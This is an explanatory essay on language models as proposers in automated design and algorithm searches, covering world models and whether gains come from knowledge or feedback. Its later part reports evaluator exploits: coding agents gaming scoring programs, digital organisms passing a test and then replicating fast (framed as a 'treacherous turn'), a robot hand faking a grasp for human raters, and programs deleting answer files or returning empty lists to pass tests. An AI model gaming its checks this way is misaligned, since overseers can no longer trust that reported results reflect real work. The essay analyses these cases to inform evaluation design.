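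Experts can also take a long time to work out what to tell the system. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking (2026)* describes AlphaEvolve users who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions.

Knowledge of the *evaluator* influenced the matrix result. The evaluator rounds each number in a candidate solution to the nearest whole or half number before checking the solution, so Novikov and colleagues asked in the prompt for solutions close to whole numbers. The evolved program came to penalize numbers far from a whole or half number. The penalty was legitimate because the rounding ensures that the solution is exact.

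A model could also work out part of an evaluator from its outputs. In the image-classifier example, the parent's scores are 0.862 for accuracy, 0.387 for a measure based on the loss, and 0.624 for "average_score". The earlier program's scores are 0.796, 0.230 and 0.513. In both cases, "average_score" is the mean of the other two, to within rounding. A model could infer from this that equal gains in accuracy and the loss-based measure raise "average_score" by the same amount.

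Models probably don't use the numbers in this way. Jiang and colleagues removed all scores from the prompts of an AlphaEvolve-style system but still showed the model the best programs. On hexagon packing, the result fell only from 0.972 to 0.970. When they restored the scores but chose the earlier programs at random, it fell to 0.786. Four other tasks showed the same pattern. They conclude that the model improves by reusing patterns from good programs and does little to relate code to scores. On this evidence, feedback helps the model mostly by determining which examples it sees. However, the experiment used small models, and larger ones may get more from the numbers.

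A model may be told as little about its *own situation* as the line in AlphaEvolve's prompt that its task is to "iteratively improve" a program. An autoresearch agent is told much more, because its instruction file describes the whole experiment, including the files it must not change. Pretraining can also provide such knowledge. Gideoni and colleagues point out that the training data of the models they used ended in January 2025, before AlphaEvolve's results came out. A newer model could know those results, and could recognise from a prompt what kind of system is running it.

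The commit messages in the 2022 experiments already depended on knowledge of people, since a diff model has to predict what a human programmer would do after writing those words. ShinkaEvolve's prompt includes the best known packing score, 2.635, and a request for a better packing. A blind search would treat 2.635 as just another number, while a language model can connect it with mathematicians, publications and records. A packing can score well without any of that knowledge.

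### One call or a working session

A model that the controller calls once per mutation doesn't choose what information it receives. *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each call to refine a program includes that program, its recent ancestors and some high-scoring alternatives. The system also saves the error logs of failed programs for later prompts. FunSearch discards programs that fail, so its model gets no information about which ideas have repeatedly crashed.

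A *coding agent* is a language model that can read files, run commands and act on the results within one session. It can look for information that nobody thought to give it. If a candidate crashes, the agent can read the error message, fix the mistake and try again before submitting anything. It can also read the scoring code, which helps it meet the evaluator's requirements and find flaws in the evaluator.

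Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, compared the two arrangements on the 26-circle problem, where the score is the sum of the radii. They used OpenEvolve, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, for single calls and built a system called Vesper for coding agents. Each had a budget of 40 million tokens and ran twice per condition. The table omits scores above 3, which the researchers treated as exploits of the scoring program.

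| Language model | Arrangement | Candidates | Tokens per candidate | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Single calls | 1,487 | 26,900 | 2.481 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Coding agent | 110 | 369,600 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | Single calls | 1,510 | 26,500 | 2.541 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | Coding agent | 452 | 89,600 | 2.63599 |

The agents produced far fewer but much better candidates. Even the cheaper model, run as an agent, beat the stronger model used in single calls. Tokens for the coding agents cost more, so the researchers also gave OpenEvolve, running GPT-5.2, enough extra tokens to match Vesper's bill of about $390, but OpenEvolve's score reached only 2.502.

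However, the experiment compares two whole systems, and OpenEvolve may be a weak example of the single-call kind. Gideoni and colleagues reached 2.63590 for $20 with a simple loop that prompts a different model for programs and includes in the prompt some earlier programs that ran. So single calls can do nearly as well on this problem, and the safest conclusion from Vesper is that tools help a great deal within a particular set-up.

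Some of Vesper's agents could search a database of everything the system had tried, with notes on what had worked, but this helped less than one might expect. With GPT-5.2-codex and a second agent screening out exploits, the best score was 2.631 with the database and 2.636 without it. The smaller model also did slightly worse with the database under the same screening. Ishibashi and colleagues suggest that consulting the database used tokens that could have gone to new candidates. Their counts support this for the smaller model, which produced 87 candidates with the database and 101 without. But the larger model produced 568 with it and 338 without, so token use can't be the whole explanation. Each condition had only two runs, so the differences may be due to chance.

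Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) give a more favourable example in *Auto-Research Arena*. They adapted Karpathy's set-up to nine goals, such as using less memory or training on less data, and compared several systems running Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Their simplest language-model system keeps one current program, tries one change at a time, and bases each proposal on the full history, including the failures. It ranked second overall with both models, ahead of several more elaborate designs. The researchers did not test it without the history, so we can't tell how much the history helped.

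### Is this knowledge a world model?

Unlike a Gaussian process, a language model can read in its prompt that the time limit has doubled and propose a larger network before any new trials. It might do so because it represents how training time, network size and loss affect each other, which would count as a world model. Or it might repeat the common advice that longer training favours larger networks. Both would lead to the same proposal here, but to different proposals in unfamiliar cases. AlphaEvolve's explanation for choosing AdamW, that it is "generally a better choice", reads more like advice, although a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

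Researchers have studied the difference in small domains where the correct model is known. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million synthetic games, it proposed an illegal move about 0.01% of the time. They then trained a second, small network (a *probe*) to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity, and the probe was wrong 1.7% of the time.

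A probe might find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also altered the model's internal activity to represent a board with one piece changed. The model's predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, with about 0.1 errors per position, compared with about 2.7 if its predictions had stayed the same. This is good evidence that the model represented the board and used that representation to choose moves.

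Accurate predictions don't guarantee such a representation. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) describes how Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained language models on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi journeys. A model trained on shortest routes gave valid directions for almost every journey. But when the researchers replaced about one in a hundred of its turns with another legal turn, only about two-thirds of its routes remained valid. The street map they reconstructed from its answers included streets that do not exist. A model trained on random walks through the same city handled detours much better, presumably because it had seen more of the streets from more directions.

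In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. But when they trained it further to predict the forces, the formula that best described its predictions looked nothing like Newton's law of gravitation and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

These models were small and learned from one kind of sequence, so the results don't transfer directly to a proposer trained on much of the internet. Evidence from real design searches is harder to interpret. When Chen and colleagues asked for the smallest network that met a quality threshold, agents arrived at looped transformers, which reuse the same layers several times, with a separate learned adjustment for each pass. Recent research had already identified almost the same combination. The agents may have worked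 out why a looped network needs the adjustment, or the models behind them may have encountered the idea in training.

"World-modelling" is therefore best treated as a matter of degree and domain. The Othello model represents one board accurately and nothing else. The taxi model is reliable on ordinary routes but poor away from them. A language-model proposer might similarly predict very well how batch size affects memory, do worse with an unusual optimizer, and have little information about who is running the experiment. A design search can tolerate the first two kinds of mistake, because each uses up a trial and the score reveals it, but the score can't correct a wrong assumption about who will read the results.

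## How much of the result comes from knowledge and how much from search?

When a language-model proposer finds a good design, the credit could go to what the model already knew or to the scores that guided the search. A comparison with random search can't separate the two, because the model brings knowledge and the loop around it adds feedback. Each can also occur without the other:

| | No feedback from earlier scores | Feedback from earlier scores |
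|---|---|---|
| **Proposer has no knowledge of the domain** | Random search | CMA-ES, Bayesian optimization |
| **Proposer has knowledge of the domain** | Independent samples from a language model | AlphaEvolve-style loops |

All four also benefit from whatever the designer built into the search space.

In independent sampling, researchers send a model the same prompt many times, score every answer and keep the best. No answer affects a later one, so the odds of success follow the same formula as for random search. The chance that any one draw succeeds is practically zero in a random search over all possible strings of characters, but for a language model it depends on what the model learned in training. Independent sampling is therefore not blind search, although Gideoni and colleagues call it random sampling. They spent $20 on samples from Gemini 2.5 Pro for the 26-circle problem and got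 a score of 2.632, close to the best result before AlphaEvolve, which was 2.634.

### Nine methods on one tuning problem

Ferreira and colleagues compared nine methods on Karpathy's task. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one graphics processor and started from Karpathy's settings, which give a val_bpb of about 0.991. They ran each method with three random seeds.

Four of the nine methods are blind, and four rely on a language model, which in the main runs is Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Two of the language-model methods are versions of LLAMBO, which uses a language model as the score model in Bayesian optimization. The ninth, Centaur, is the hybrid of CMA-ES and a language model from the running example. The researchers also ran Centaur and the code-editing method with Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model.

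| Method | What it can change | Best val_bpb (mean ± standard deviation) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur, 27B model | 14 settings | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Opus 4.6 editing code | Whole script | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 14 settings | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
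| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| 27B model editing code | Whole script | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, original design | 14 settings | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version | 14 settings | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| 27B model choosing settings | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

Excluding the hybrid, the blind methods that learn from scores did best on the 14 settings, and the 27B model did worse than random search. The model settled early in a narrow region, and its best result barely improved on the starting point. With each setting's range rescaled from 0 to 1, its consecutive trials were 0.057 apart on average, compared with 0.58 for CMA-ES and 1.38 for random search. Its 1% crash rate is therefore weak evidence that it understood the memory limit, since a search that stays near a configuration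 that fits in memory will rarely crash.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that avoiding memory failures mattered more than searching widely, but their trial counts cast some doubt on this. The budget limited time, not trials, and a crash took less than 30 seconds, so random search made up for many of its failures by running 568 trials. About 250 of them fitted in memory, compared with about 280 for CMA-ES, a difference that seems too small to explain the gap in results. SMAC also did well even though more than a third of its trials failed.

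The crash rates suggest that some language models make poor use of feedback. The original LLAMBO design includes failed trials in its model's prompt, but nearly half of its later trials ran out of memory. The Optuna version's 61% crash rate is not evidence of the same weakness, because that version leaves failed trials out of the score model's input.

TPE and Opus 4.6 are too close to call, with means that differ by only 0.0002. With three seeds each, the standard error of the difference is √(0.0019²/3 + 0.0027²/3), or about 0.0019, nearly ten times the gap. Opus 4.6 could also rewrite the whole script, so the two methods differ in search space as well as proposer. The researchers report no run in which Opus 4.6 chose the 14 settings by itself, which would have separated the two effects.

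### What the language model adds to the hybrid

Centaur gives its language model 30% of the trials. In those trials, the model receives CMA-ES's proposal, mean, step size and covariance matrix, as well as the five best configurations and the last 20 trials. The 27B model replaced the proposal every time, and a 0.8B model did so 95% of the time. CMA-ES then updates its distribution from the result, whether it or the language model chose the values.

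With Opus 4.6, Centaur had the best average of any method. The hybrid was also more reliable than CMA-ES alone. CMA-ES's best seed scored 0.9741, almost the same as Centaur's average with Opus 4.6, but its worst scored 0.9829. With the 27B model in the hybrid, the standard deviation between seeds fell from 0.0036 to 0.0005. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the language model's knowledge keeps an unlucky run from drifting.

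That may be right, but the evidence also fits another explanation. CMA-ES can narrow its search too early, and an occasional jump to other values might help it whether or not knowledge guides the jump. The 0.8B model, which presumably has far less knowledge than Opus 4.6, reached 0.9744 when given only 10% of the trials. In the one run with a reported count, the language model proposed 88 of the 275 trials and set 6 of the 24 new records. About 7% of its trials set a record, compared with about 10% of those that CMA-ES chose. A version of Centaur that made random replacements would help distinguish the two explanations, but it was not among the nine methods.

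The result depended heavily on how the trials were split between the 27B model and CMA-ES. It was 0.9746 when the model had half the trials and 0.9902 when it had 80%, which is far worse than CMA-ES alone. Each figure comes from only two seeds.

### Sampling against evolution

In Karpathy's task, the strongest alternatives to the language model were blind search methods. Blind search is hopeless for writing whole programs, so the useful comparison there is between a language model with an evolutionary loop and the same model without one.

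Gideoni and colleagues made that comparison on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work, with a budget of $20 for each method on each problem. ShinkaEvolve represented the elaborate systems, and the two simpler methods were independent sampling and sequential conditioned sampling. Sequential conditioned sampling generates a batch of programs, then includes three of them, with their scores, in each prompt for the next batch. It picks those three at random from the programs that ran, so a high score doesn't improve a program's chance of selection.

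Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so sequential sampling's six-to-three lead may not mean much. But if ShinkaEvolve's success came mostly from its elaborate selection, the methods without it should have done worse.

A bigger effort did produce better results on some problems. One was the kissing problem in 11 dimensions, where the goal is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one. ShinkaEvolve reached 402 and both simple methods reached 438, while AlphaEvolve had found 593, probably with a much larger budget and more expert guidance. Methods that perform equally well on a $20 budget may therefore differ on a larger one.

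Gideoni and colleagues also gave ShinkaEvolve's expert hints for packing circles to the two simple methods. The hints had seemed to help ShinkaEvolve, but they made both simple methods worse. Independent sampling's result fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and sequential sampling's from 2.636 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that someone wrote the hints to correct ShinkaEvolve's mistakes. If so, a prompt can contain the results of an earlier search, in which a person tried the system, saw what went wrong and added advice.

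The largest gain came from changing the search space. One of the nine problems, the uncertainty inequality, concerns a function f and its Fourier transform f̂. Let A(f) be the distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. For suitable functions, the product A(f) × A(f̂) can't fall below some constant C, so every example puts an upper limit on C. Mathematicians had built f from four polynomials with adjustable weights and reached a limit of 0.3523. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods adjusted the same weights and reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight polynomials and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482.

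The new formulation improved the limit by 0.0039, about twenty times as much as the search within the old one did. The larger family includes every function in the smaller one, because the extra weights can be zero, so its best function can't be worse. No search over four weights could have found the new result, however much the proposer knew. The decisive knowledge in this case came from the people who set the problem.

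When the evaluator is noisy, a good result may also be due to luck. A search that keeps the best of many noisy measurements tends to keep a lucky one, so its reported score overstates how good the design is. In another experiment, Gideoni and colleagues had several systems design *scaffolds*, arrangements of language-model calls that answer competition mathematics questions. The winning scaffolds lost more than 10% in accuracy on a new set of questions. A simple majority vote over repeated answers lost only about 5%, which gives some idea of how much harder the new questions were.

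### The same comparison at equal cost

Most comparisons measure search effort by the number of candidates, but Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* that some candidates take more tokens than others. An evolutionary prompt contains the current program and some earlier ones, and it grows as the run proceeds, whereas an independent sample needs only the task description. In their logs, an evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens and an independent sample between 4,000 and 6,000. Evolutionary search therefore uses about six times as many tokens for the same number of candidates.

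Oved and colleagues replayed 600 runs by three evolutionary systems on five tasks, all with GPT-5 mini, and compared them with 8,000 independent samples per task. With equal token budgets, evolution's best score was at most 5% higher in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task, including one where it was slightly lower. In the other three it was 23–28% higher. All three involved the Heilbronn problem, which asks for an arrangement of points that makes the smallest triangle formed by any three of them as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think this problem allows a long series of small improvements, so editing a good program keeps helping.

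With equal numbers of candidates, evolution's average lead over programs the model wrote from the task description alone was 9%, a modest gain given that evolution had about six times the budget. Matching the number of tokens reduced the lead to 7%. Removing programs that exploited the scorer made a much larger difference, cutting one system's lead on a scheduling task from a factor of five to 2%.

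However, a 4% lead may be all that matters if the aim is a new record. A packing of 26 circles that falls 4% short of the record of 2.635 scores about 2.53, which no mathematician would find interesting. The comparison also stopped when the independent samples ran out. By then evolution was still improving, while further sampling had stopped helping on circle packing, so Oved and colleagues regard their margins as lower bounds.

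The margins also depend on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, results on the two mathematical tasks were much the same as before. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the other three tasks, evolution led by 30% on average at equal cost. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data to many places cheaply, it led by 53–59% with Gemini, compared with at most 5% with GPT-5 mini. This may be because a model that seldom writes a good program at the first attempt gains more from seeing its better attempts again.

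### Do language models respond to the results?

The experiment by Jiang and colleagues suggested that an evolutionary loop can benefit from feedback even if its language model ignores the scores. To test whether the model itself uses the feedback, an experimenter has to let it choose the candidates and then alter the results it receives.

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, did this with genetic experiments. The task is to find genes that have a certain effect, such as changing the production of an immune signal, when a laboratory switches them off. Each dataset covers more than 18,000 genes, of which 654 to 943 have the effect and count as *hits*. In each of five rounds, the model names 128 new genes and receives their results. The design comes from *BioDiscoveryAgent* (2024), which had reported that its model used both prior knowledge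 and experimental observations. Gupta and colleagues compared the normal version with one in which they shuffled the results, so that each gene appeared with another gene's outcome.

The table adds up the average number of hits over five datasets. Choosing genes at random found 152.

| Language model | Hits with true results | Hits with shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2, 7B | 139 | 150 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 183 | 195 |
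| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 265 | 270 |

None of the models did worse when shuffling made their information false. Claude found about 75% more hits than random choice and kept all of that advantage after the shuffling, so the advantage must have come from what the model knew beforehand. Qwen did no better than random choice. A simple blind method, which fits a linear formula to numerical descriptions of the genes, found 421 hits, which shows that the results contained usable information, provided that someone supplies a measure of which genes are alike.

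These models date from 2024. *Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 20 large genetic screens, with ten rounds of 100 genes each. It removed the results instead of shuffling them, so the model still had a list of the genes it had already tried. The main measure is the number of hits divided by the number expected from random choice. Every language model tested did worse without the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.71 with them and 4.38 without, and GLM-5.1 scored 4.00 and 3.65.

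Newer models do use feedback, but not much. Random choice scores 1 by definition, so Gemini kept about 91% of its advantage over chance when it received no results. GPT-5.6 Sol, a mid-2026 model, scored 4.81 when given results, slightly better than Gemini, but the main comparison has no score for it without results. Edwards and colleagues also cite a shuffling experiment by Wainrib and colleagues in which sufficiently capable models benefited substantially from feedback, so the size of the effect is still disputed.

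*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) suggests that such experiments should include placebo feedback as a control. Two Qwen models wrote tests to catch faulty programs, either in independent attempts or over three rounds with feedback. Compared with independent attempts, the rounds with real feedback raised the share of faults the newer model caught by 2.7 percentage points, and rounds with placebo feedback raised it by 3.2. For the older model, real feedback lowered the share by 6.1 points and placebo feedback lowered it by 6.2. Going through several rounds changed the results for both models, but the content of the feedback had no detectable effect. The placebo comparison was not part of the original plan, and its margins of error don't rule out an effect of a point or two.

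A network trained for the purpose can learn much more from results. Edwards and colleagues trained one on 1,349 earlier screens to choose the next genes from the results so far. Alone, it scored 4.83. Gemini was stronger in the first rounds and then levelled off, while the network started slowly and kept improving. When Gemini chose the genes for three rounds and the network for the remaining seven, the score rose to 5.67. As in Centaur, the best arrangement used a language model for part of the search and a program designed to learn from scores for the rest.

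### Dividing the credit

The genetic screens provide a figure for each cell of the opening table. The closest match for feedback without a language model's knowledge is Probability-of-Hit, a method that fits a score model to each new screen.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **No knowledge of the domain** | 1.04 (random choice) | 2.41 (Probability-of-Hit) |
| **Knowledge of the domain** | 4.38 (Gemini without results) | 4.71 (Gemini with results) |

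The match is imperfect, because Probability-of-Hit and Gemini use feedback in different ways, and a score model presumably needs some description of the genes. Still, "how much" has no single answer, because the split depends on whether knowledge or feedback is added first. The score rises by 3.67 from the top left to the bottom right. Feedback accounts for 0.33 of that (9%) if it is added second, and 1.37 (37%) if it is added first. The shares differ because either one can lead the search to some of the same genes, and the gain from those genes is counted toward whichever is added first.

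An experimenter can change either knowledge or search while holding the other fixed, by shuffling the results, sampling with the same resources or replacing the model's choices with random ones. Gupta and colleagues tested random choices in a hybrid where Claude 4 Sonnet named a few promising genes and a program tested their nearest neighbours. Replacing Claude's genes with random ones reduced the total from 454 hits to 240. Without a test of this kind, a good result shows very little about its source. For example, TPE reached 0.9768 with no information about transformers and Opus 4.6 reached 0.9770 with a great deal of it, so nobody could tell from the scores alone which proposer had that information.

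The shuffling experiment also helps test whether the proposer is an agent. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A model that names equally good genes whether the reported outcomes are true or false shows no sign of adapting in this way, however much biology it knows. But shuffling is a crude test, because it replaces a real pattern with noise, which gives even a good learner nothing to adapt to. A better test would report a consistent but different pattern, for example by swapping the results of two families of genes, and check whether the model's choices change to match.

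## Can a search exploit its evaluator without understanding it?

A blind search can exploit its evaluator without understanding it. It has no information about what the designer intended, so it builds on high-scoring candidates in the same way whether they did the task or benefited from a flaw in the scoring. Researchers found such exploits in evolved circuits, digital organisms and game controllers years before anyone used a language model as a proposer.

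### A radio instead of an oscillator

Paul Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady frequency. Engineers normally set the frequency with a capacitor, and he wanted to do without one. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe the board he built, on which a computer could connect ten transistors in different patterns by opening and closing electronic switches. An evolutionary algorithm chose the switch settings. The computer then set up each circuit and measured its output 20 times over two milliseconds. The score was

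score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|) if f > 60 Hz, and otherwise a

Here a is the average amplitude of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of the 20 readings, and k is a constant. The ratio rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket rewards a frequency close to the target of 25,000 Hz. Layzell added the 60 Hz limit so that a circuit couldn't score frequency points from the hum of the 50 Hz British mains supply.

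The amplitude term rewarded any strong output, even noise. Layzell needed it because a network of transistors hardly ever oscillates by chance. When he rewarded only real oscillation, the search had no partial successes to improve on.

Ten of the 20 runs produced true oscillators within 1% of the target. But some circuits that scored well did not oscillate stably, and an oscilloscope showed a weak signal with a rapidly changing frequency. They had apparently amplified radio signals from nearby computers, and these signals stayed steady long enough to earn a good score. The board's metal tracks served as an aerial, connected to an open switch with an extremely high resistance.

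Nobody had deliberately included an aerial in the search space. The algorithm chose only switch settings, but each pattern of settings was a physical circuit in a room full of electronics. Even some of the true oscillators depended on the room and stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because its programmer would have had to include radio waves in advance.

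### Organisms that stopped replicating

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from people who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. One comes from Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University. His digital organisms were short programs that copied themselves. An organism that performed certain tasks could run its code faster, and so replicate faster.

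The story comes from the research behind *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (Wilke, Wang and colleagues, 2001), which found that frequent mutation can favour a group of related genotypes with a high average replication rate over the genotype that replicates fastest. Ofria wanted to study robustness to mutation separately from faster replication, so he tried to block every mutation that made an organism replicate faster. After each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

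Replication rates held steady at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main environment.

The Alignment Forum post *treacherous turns in the wild* presents this as a real example of a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well during testing and then misbehaves once it is in use. The post introduces the story with a warning about learned systems "realizing they're being tested". But selection can produce the same behavior without any such realization. Consider three invented mutations:

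| Mutation | In the test | In the main environment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicates faster on all inputs | Faster than its parent | Never returns there | The system deletes it |
| Replicates at the old speed | Same as its parent | No advantage | It survives but doesn't spread |
| Replicates faster, but stops on the test's inputs | Stops | Faster than its parent | It survives and spreads |

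The third mutant needs only code that makes it stop when an input has a particular value. It needs no information about Ofria, the test or the threat of deletion. It would also stop if the same inputs appeared in the main environment, where stopping would not benefit it.

Ofria's next change supports this explanation. He gave the test environment the same random distribution of inputs as the main one, so the inputs no longer distinguished the two. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because the organisms now randomly switched between performing and not performing the tasks that sped up replication. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. In a simple model, an organism that performs the task with probability p passes with probability 1 − p and then gains an advantage proportional to p. Its expected advantage is therefore proportional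 to p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. This strategy works even though the organism can't detect the test.

Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. The story doesn't rule out that some organisms represented the test in a richer way, but their behavior can be explained without assuming they did.

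*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a case that looks even more like deceit. Researchers trained a robot hand to grasp objects by reinforcement learning, using human judgments of video clips as the reward. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Movements that looked like grasping earned more reward, so training could have produced this behavior without the system representing the people who watched the clips. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

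### A controller that stopped the fireballs

The test in Ofria's experiment was a few lines of code, whereas Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, used a neural network as the evaluator. They wanted to train a controller for a video game in which monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They first recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a network to predict what would happen next, including whether the player would die. They then trained the controller in this network instead of the real game.

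The controller was a simple formula with 1,088 adjustable weights. CMA-ES proposed sets of weights and received only the total survival time for each. It had no information about monsters, fireballs or the simulator's errors.

In early experiments, the search found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing in some games. Even when a fireball began to form, the controller could move in a way that made it disappear. The real game has no such loophole. The simulator was wrong about situations that were rare or absent in its training data, and CMA-ES favoured weights that led the player into those situations because the player survived longer there. Ha and Schmidhuber think this was easier because the controller's inputs included the simulator's internal state, which a normal player would never see.

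To counter this, they raised a parameter called the temperature, which made the simulator's predictions more random. The companion paper, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), also reports that this helps prevent such exploits. The table shows how long controllers survived on average after training at different temperatures.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the simulator | Steps survived in the real game |
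|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random movement | – | 210 |

The top row probably isn't an exploit, although it looks like the most dramatic one. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters don't fire no matter what the player does, so almost any controller gets close to the maximum score. CMA-ES then has almost no differences in score to learn from, and its controller does no better in the real game than random movement. The controller that made fireballs disappear is better evidence of an exploit, because it had to move in particular ways to do so.

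This case also shows that a proposer can exploit a flawed world model without having one of its own. The simulator that served as the evaluator was the flawed world model, and the proposer found its flaws with no model of the game or of the simulator.

### How common are blind exploits?

Lehman and colleagues invited anecdotes through mailing lists and selected 32 stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. They conclude that surprises are common in digital evolution. That may be true, but the collection can't establish it because it doesn't count the searches in which nothing surprising happened. They suggest surveying researchers to find out how common surprises are.

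Dharna and colleagues' collection has the same problem. It presents 26 stories from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented, and mostly leaves out demonstrations that researchers staged to see whether a model would misbehave. Even Bird and Layzell, who report how many runs produced true oscillators, don't say how many circuits turned out to be radios.

One well-documented case is enough to show that blind exploits are possible. The collections are also useful for working out what makes them possible.

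### What a blind exploit needs

A blind search can find an exploit under three conditions:

- The exploit lies in the search space.
- The evaluator gives it a higher score than the honest candidates it competes with.
- The search can reach it, either by one lucky step or by a chain of steps that each raise the score.

A student competition at the University of Texas in 1997 illustrates the first condition. The programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, encoded its moves in a way that allowed enormous coordinates. It won many games by playing very far away, because its opponents expanded their representation of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed. With a different encoding, that move might not have been in the search space. Similarly, none of the 14 settings in Karpathy's script can make it train on the evaluation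 text, so no search over them could find that exploit.

The second condition depends on details of the scoring. GenProg, a program that repairs software by evolution, had to fix a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

In another program-repair experiment, a single lucky step was enough to exploit the evaluator, which compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files when it ran, and the evaluator then gave perfect scores to that program and all its competitors.

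A search needs less luck to find an exploit that fills a large part of the search space. Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier, and almost immediately got nearly perfect scores. The simulator sometimes recorded a force as zero when it was too large for the computer to store, so any design that produced a large enough force could appear extremely gentle.

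In 1994 Karl Sims scored virtual creatures on their average speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping that they would learn to walk. Instead, they became tall and rigid and fell over. A slightly taller creature has more energy to release when it falls, so the creatures probably became tall through a series of small increases in height, each of which improved the score. Sims fixed the problem by letting the creatures settle before he measured their speed.

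A search can sometimes succeed even when some of its steps make things worse. Richard Lenski and colleagues evolved digital organisms that could test whether two numbers were equal, which was a legitimate goal rather than an exploit. Some of the mutations that led to this ability made the organisms worse, and two of them halved their fitness. A population can sometimes get past such mutations if the weaker variants survive long enough to mutate again.

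None of the three conditions requires anyone to know about the flaw. A simple evolutionary method playing the Atari game *Q\*bert* found a sequence of moves that made the game award points almost without limit, raising the record from about 24,000 points to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, had not known about the bug.

### A shortcut with 20 choices

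Whether a search finds an exploit can depend more on whether the evaluator gives credit for partial progress than on the size of the search space. Suppose an exploit works only if 20 yes-or-no choices in a design are all correct, which is one combination out of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. If the evaluator gives no partial credit, a search that draws all 20 choices at random will need about a million trials on average, or about ten years at five minutes per trial.

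Now suppose that the score rises with each correct choice. The search changes one randomly selected choice at a time and keeps the change only if the score improves. When k choices are still wrong, the chance of correcting one is k/20, so the average wait is 20/k trials. Starting with every choice wrong, the expected total is

20 × (1/20 + 1/19 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 72 trials

This would take six hours, and the search still has no information about what any of the choices do.

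A proposer with relevant knowledge might not need partial credit. If it writes the complete shortcut in one of every hundred attempts, it will take 100 attempts on average to find it. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which the evaluator credits only complete groups of five correct choices and the search redraws one group at a time.

| Search | What earns credit | Average trials needed | Chance of success within 100 trials |
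|---|---|---|---|
| Draws all 20 choices at random | Only the complete shortcut | 1,048,576 | 0.01% |
| Redraws one group of five, keeps gains | Each complete group | 267 (starting with no group complete) | 8.5% |
| Changes one choice, keeps gains | Each correct choice | 72 (from the worst start) | 89% |
| Writes the shortcut one time in a hundred | Only the complete shortcut | 100 | 63% |

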